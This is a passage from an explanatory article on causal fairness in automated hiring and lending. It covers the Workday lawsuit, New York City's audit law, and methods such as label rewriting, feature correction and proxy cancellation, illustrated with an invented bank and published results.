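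Workday opposed that request on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the collective. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and could not analyse age because the data didn't include it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

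The disparate impact claim in the case concerns how the software affects the gap between groups, whereas a path analysis examines how race or age affects the decision. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most applications fail everywhere. The plaintiffs say that Workday's system handled over 356 million applications and 27 million offers in 2024, or about 13 applications per offer. Comparing rejection rates by race and age at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on would be much more informative.

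The plaintiffs may never get the data for such a comparison. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday keep the results of its own bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which it did not legally control, although some of those customers had said that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. She ordered Workday to produce its federal reports on its own workforce, but these count only people who were hired, the group that was most misleading in the example above.

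### What New York City's audits measure

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The city's rules define the main measure, the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The rules define the groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

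The law sets no minimum ratio, though federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio doesn't adjust for qualifications or separate direct from indirect effects, and it takes the pool of applicants as given.

Suppose a tool had made the decisions in the first example, where every woman lost 10 points. The impact ratio would be 1.00 for women and 0.92 for men, which suggests a slight disadvantage for men. The model that saw only job titles would get a ratio of 0.43 for women, although gender had no direct effect. That ratio is a good reason to investigate the model, but an employer who compared the two ratios would look for direct discrimination in the wrong tool.

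Ratios are easy to calculate and require no agreement about a graph, so they are practical for a law that covers thousands of employers. They would be more useful if auditors also had to report the effect of swapping names in any tool that reads them. Compliance is a more basic problem. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, but *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. The required audits also leave out age and disability, so they would not have measured the disparity that the 15,000 people in the Workday collective allege.

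## Removing a forbidden effect from data or model

When an audit finds an effect that nobody can defend, the bank or employer has to decide what to change. If loan officers are still refusing people because of race, the officers are the first problem. But their past refusals stay in the training data, and a model trained on that data can repeat them even after the officers have left. Researchers have proposed four main ways to repair the data or the model.

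| Repair | What it changes | Does the bank need each new applicant's race? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the labels | Approval rates in the training data | Only if race is a model input |
| Constraining the fit | The model's parameters | Only if race is a model input |
| Correcting features | The applicants' recorded features | Yes |
| Cancelling a proxy | The weight on the proxy | No |

All four require a causal graph and the race of past applicants.

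### Rewriting the labels

The method of Zhang and colleagues leaves the applicants' features alone and changes only the probability of approval for each combination of race and features. It looks for new probabilities that bring both the direct effect and the effect through unjustified features down to their 5-point threshold. Many sets of probabilities would do this, so the method picks the one closest to the original data by minimising

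Σ [P′(v) − P(v)]²

P(v) is the share of records with a given combination of values, including the decision, and P′(v) is that share after the repair. A program then draws a new dataset from the repaired distribution, and the bank trains its model on the new dataset.

The invented bank reveals a weakness in this approach. Of its 21-point gap, 5 points are direct, 6 pass through income and 10 pass through postcode. If postcode is the forbidden feature, solving the problem exactly gives these approval rates for Black applicants:

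| Postcode and income | Share of Black applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, high | 12% | 75% | 64.6% |
| Good, low | 18% | 45% | 38.1% |
| Adverse, high | 28% | 55% | 57.1% |
| Adverse, low | 42% | 25% | 26.4% |

The effect through postcode falls from 10 points to 5, as required, but most of the change comes from refusing more Black applicants in good postcodes. The formula gives little weight to changes in small groups, and this group is small. The overall approval rate falls from 43% to 41.7% for Black applicants and from 64% to 63.7% for white applicants, so the gap grows from 21 points to 22. The constraint limits only how much Black applicants lose by living in an adverse postcode, and refusing more of those in good postcodes is one way to satisfy it. Anyone using the method should compare approval rates before and after, or add a rule that no group's rate may fall.

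If a recanting witness makes the forbidden effect impossible to compute, Zhang and colleagues cut every forbidden path that runs from that variable to the decision. This is guaranteed to remove the effect, but it can also discard legitimate information.

### Why clean data did not give clean predictions

In the Adult data, the repair reduced the effect of sex through marital status from 0.175 to 0.049. In the Dutch census, it reduced the direct effect from 0.220 to 0.050. Both results are at or just below the limit of 0.05 because the method makes only the changes needed to meet that limit.

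Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on repaired Adult records and tested them on unrepaired ones. They did the same with three earlier methods. The table shows the results for a support vector machine. A decision tree gave almost the same figures.

| Method | Indirect effect in the training data | Indirect effect in the predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.049 | 0.041 | 80.5% |
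| Disparate impact removal | 0.050 | 0.167 | 81.5% |
| Local massaging | 0.288 | 0.271 | 76.8% |
| Local preferential sampling | 0.174 | 0.192 | 76.6% |

Disparate impact removal, which Michael Feldman and co-authors published in 2015, deletes sex from the data and changes the other features until they no longer reveal it. The training data then passed the test, but the predictions still showed nearly all of the original effect. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. The likely reason is that the method changed the features in the training records but not those of the people whose outcomes were predicted.

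The same thing would happen at the invented bank if it rewrote the postcodes in its training data so that 45% of each group had an adverse one. Postcode would no longer be linked to race in that data, so the effect through postcode would be zero. But the model would still learn that people with adverse postcodes get refused. Among real applicants, 70% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants would have adverse postcodes, so the gap would return. Rewriting the labels avoids this because it changes what the model learns about postcodes.

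The two older methods did not remove the indirect effect even from the training data. Both also created a direct effect of 0.142 in favour of women.

The accuracy column is easy to misread. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a model that always predicted a low income would be right about 76% of the time. Accuracy here also means agreement with the original labels. If those labels were the decisions of biased loan officers, a model would gain accuracy by copying their bias, and losing a point of accuracy could be a sign that the repair had worked.

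### Constraining the fit

In 2018, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed training the model to fit the data as well as it can while keeping the effect along forbidden paths within a chosen range.

Deleting columns can leave part of a forbidden effect in the model. Suppose the invented bank decides that only income is acceptable and retrains on income alone. High earners are more often white and more often live in good postcodes, so the weight on income now includes part of the effect of race and postcode. A high income adds 33 points to the predicted chance of approval instead of 30, and the gap is 6.6 points instead of 6. The bank would do better to train on all the columns, including race, and then give everyone the same value for race and postcode when it calculates the scores. This keeps the weight on income at 30 points and the gap at exactly 6.

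Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, turn this into a general rule. Every forbidden effect must be zero in the predictions, and every permitted effect must be as large as it is in the labels. A neural network has no single coefficient for race that the analyst could set to zero, so they add a penalty to the training objective:

λ × Σ (effect in the predictions − target)²

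The sum covers the direct, indirect and spurious effects. To choose λ, they train a network with a value from the middle of the range and test on held-out records whether any effect differs detectably from its target. If one does, they try a larger λ; otherwise, they try a smaller one. They repeat this until the range is narrow enough.

This search is risky for a small lender. With only a few minority applicants in the held-out records, the test will rarely detect a remaining effect, so the search will select a weak penalty and may leave much of the effect in place. The lender should report a confidence interval for the remaining effect.

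### Correcting the features

Silvia Chiappa's 2019 method corrects the features that lie on forbidden paths. For each applicant, it separates the part of a feature that race explains from the part specific to the applicant. It then rebuilds the feature as if the applicant belonged to a reference group, keeping the applicant-specific part.

Suppose Black applicants have had credit for 8 years on average and white applicants for 11, and the bank considers this effect of race forbidden. A Black applicant with 9 years is one year above the group's average, so the corrected figure is 12, one year above the white average. If credit history length affects a later feature, such as a credit limit, the bank must then recalculate that feature too, so it has to correct features in causal order. When the relationships aren't simple sums, Chiappa's method has to infer the part specific to the applicant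 as a hidden variable.

A yes-or-no feature has no such personal surplus to carry over. At the invented bank, 70% of Black applicants have adverse postcodes, and only 20% would if they were white. The correction must therefore move five in every seven of those with adverse postcodes to a good one, without knowing which five. One option is to average over the possibilities, so that an adverse postcode counts against a Black applicant by 5.7 points instead of 20.

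The correction raises a Black applicant's 9 years of credit to 12 but leaves a white applicant with the same record at 9, so it openly uses race in the decision. In the United States, it would invite a claim of disparate treatment.

#### Two extensions from 2026

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* applies feature correction to fictional profiles, such as job applicants for testing an employment service. The program estimates from survey data how education, employment and salary depend on sex and age. It removes the effects that the user has forbidden, draws a set of values and tells the language model to write a story containing them. The researchers tried this with four language models and five outcomes. When they removed all the effects, the 95% interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 combinations.

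That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the language model no longer chooses the attributes. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it works with commercial models. But it doesn't correct values that the user supplies. If a prompt gives a woman's education and asks for her salary, any forbidden effect of sex on education is already in the prompt.

All of these methods compare one group with another, which is awkward for age because the ages from 18 to 75 form 1,653 pairs. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) uses slopes instead. If each extra year of age adds 0.1 prior offences, and each prior offence adds 2 points to a risk score, the effect along that path is 0.2 points a year. This product must be zero on a forbidden path, while each slope on a permitted path must match the slope in the data. Sometimes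 no model can meet both requirements, so the algorithm lets the user trade one against the other.

### Cancelling a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues, whose test for proxy discrimination lets a model use postcode if the effects of postcode on the score cancel out, show how to build such a model when all the relationships are linear:

1. Set postcode to a fixed value, which removes the arrows into it.
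2. Substitute the other equations into the formula for the score, until it contains only race, postcode and noise.
3. Require the total weight on postcode to be zero.
4. Fit the remaining weights to the data.

Suppose the score depends on savings and postcode. An adverse postcode lowers savings by $2,000, and being Black lowers them by $3,000 in other ways. The procedure's score adds $2,000 to the savings of everyone with an adverse postcode, whatever their race.

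The $2,000 that the bank adds back has to be the causal effect of postcode on savings. If the bank compared average savings in the two kinds of postcode, it would find a difference of about $3,500, because 78% of the applicants in adverse postcodes are Black, against 27% in good ones. Adding back $3,500 would overcorrect, and applicants would get a higher score for having an adverse postcode. Comparing people of the same race gives the right figure, provided no unrecorded factor affects both postcode and savings.

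The repair removes only the part of the racial difference that comes through postcode. Black applicants start with $4,000 less in savings on average and still have $3,000 less after the correction. The sceptic would want to remove the rest as well, while keeping, say, the influence of income on savings. Kilbertus and colleagues show that this generally requires race as an input. Without it, the obvious solution is to ignore savings, which also removes the permitted effect of income. A ban on using race can therefore rule out the more precise repair. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well the procedure works on real data.

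### What a cutoff adds

A repaired score can still lead to a large gap in decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. A model given only each applicant's sex learns those two probabilities. If the company then hires everyone with a score of at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women. This widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

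The margin complement is the difference between the decision (1 or 0) and the score. It splits among the direct, indirect and spurious paths in the same way as the gap itself. Under the standard fairness model, the best possible score has the same path effects as the labels, so any effect beyond those comes from the cutoff.

The invented bank's repaired score, which depends only on income, is 68.5% for applicants with high incomes and 38.5% for the rest. The gap in average scores between the races is 6 points. As with the race-blind model, a cutoff of 50% turns this into a gap of 20 points in approvals. The cutoff doesn't bring back any forbidden effect, but it more than triples the permitted one.

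Whether this is acceptable depends on what the bank may excuse. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish *weak* business necessity, which allows the effect already in the labels but does not allow the cutoff to enlarge it, from *strong* business necessity, which allows both. In their view, courts and regulators should say which one they mean. The weak version is hard to satisfy with a simple cutoff. The bank could instead approve each applicant at random with a probability equal to the score, but few applicants would accept being chosen that way.

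A cutoff can also shrink an effect. In another of their examples, hiring depends on sex and on whether the applicant has a PhD. They report that the cutoff enlarges both the direct and the indirect effect, but their formula fits only a qualification measured on a continuous scale. An applicant either has a PhD or doesn't, so if men had only a small advantage, the company would hire everyone with a PhD and nobody without one, and the direct effect would disappear. Only recalculating the effects for the final decisions shows how the cutoff changed them.

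### The accuracy cost of each path

Removing an effect usually makes predictions fit the labels less well. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* measures this for each path as *excess loss*, the increase in prediction error when the model may no longer use that path. Since the increase can depend on which paths the analyst has already removed, Plečko and Bareinboim average it over all six orders of removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects. For each path, they then divide the reduction in the gap by the excess loss to show how much the gap shrinks per unit of added error.

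Removing one effect can reduce accuracy far more than removing another. At the invented bank, suppose we measure error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the decision. Ignoring the 5-point race penalty raises the error by about 0.0006. Ignoring postcode raises it by 0.0099, about 16 times as much, but narrows the gap by only twice as much. Ignoring postcode adds more error because postcode also distinguishes between applicants of the same race.

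Similarly, in US census data on salaries from 2018, removing the indirect effect of sex lowered accuracy the most, and removing the direct effect reduced the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost. For the COMPAS and credit card data, the measure was AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random person who reoffended or defaulted above a random person who didn't.

| Data | Effect removed | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in the gap |
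|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | Indirect | About 12% | 5 points |
| COMPAS, race | Spurious | About 6% | 3 points |
| COMPAS, race | Direct | Negligible | Not stated |
| Credit card defaults, sex | Indirect | About 5% | 1.5 points |

For the credit card data, the direct and spurious effects were too close to zero for their removal to make a detectable difference.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This is partly true by definition, because a restricted model can't fit the same data better than the best unrestricted one. How much the lost accuracy matters depends on what the labels record. A bank loses money if its model gets worse at predicting default, but it may lose nothing if the labels are past loan officers' decisions and the model gets worse at predicting those.

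### Would everyone prefer a different rule?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a more fundamental objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They argue that a decision rule designed to satisfy a causal definition of fairness is almost always worse, for everyone with a stake in it, than some rule that ignores the definition.

Their main example is a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. The value of admitting an applicant is their chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ if they belong to an underrepresented group. People may disagree about the size of λ, but all agree that it isn't negative.

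Suppose the college admits a Black applicant with a 60% chance of graduating and rejects another Black applicant with an 80% chance. Swapping the two would produce more graduates on average and leave the racial mix unchanged, so everyone would prefer the swap, however much they value diversity. A rule that leaves no such swaps has to admit the applicants most likely to graduate within each group, though the cutoff may differ between groups. Causal definitions of fairness usually conflict with this. Some require equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and again among those who wouldn't. Others depend on the test scores applicants would have had if they were of another race. Some of the gain from the swaps can also go toward admitting more minority students, so the college can have both more graduates and more diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues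 therefore warn that causal fairness rules can harm the groups they were meant to protect.

They define counterfactual fairness as requiring that, among applicants with the same race and test score, the admission rate stay the same if their race changes. They prove that the college must then admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. This is because the applicants with the highest chance of admission might have had any of a range of scores if their race were different, and their average chance across those scores must still equal the highest chance. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so all those scores must carry the same chance of admission.

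This argument holds only if the imagined scores are uncertain and widely spread. If being Black lowered every applicant's score by exactly five points, the college could satisfy the definition without a lottery by setting the cutoff five points lower for Black applicants.

The general result also requires that everyone rank applicants of the same race in the same order, and that one student's chance of graduating not depend on who else gets in. "Almost always" is a mathematical statement about all possible populations of applicants, and exceptions exist. Nilforoshan and colleagues also point out that finding the best rule that satisfies a path-specific definition is difficult, since it requires first estimating the effects along the chosen paths.

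One defense of these repairs is that the better rule may be illegal, since it generally needs a separate cutoff for each race and the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023. This defense applies only to repairs that cancel a proxy, because correcting features also treats applicants differently by race.

The result also assumes that the college is pursuing the right outcome. Graduation is a reasonable goal, but a bank that trained a model on its officers' past approvals would be maximising agreement with the officers, which is not necessarily a benefit. Finally, the theorem applies only to preferences about results. It does not apply to someone who thinks it wrong to penalise people for the effects of segregation even when doing so produces more graduates.

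Plečko and Bareinboim accept the result and measure the lost value path by path. They note that this loss is already a factor in employment law when less discriminatory alternatives are assessed. Before adopting a repair, a bank can make a similar comparison by counting the loans each group would get and the defaults that would follow. This comparison should show the invented bank that the rewritten labels are a problem, because both groups would get fewer loans and the gap between them would be wider.
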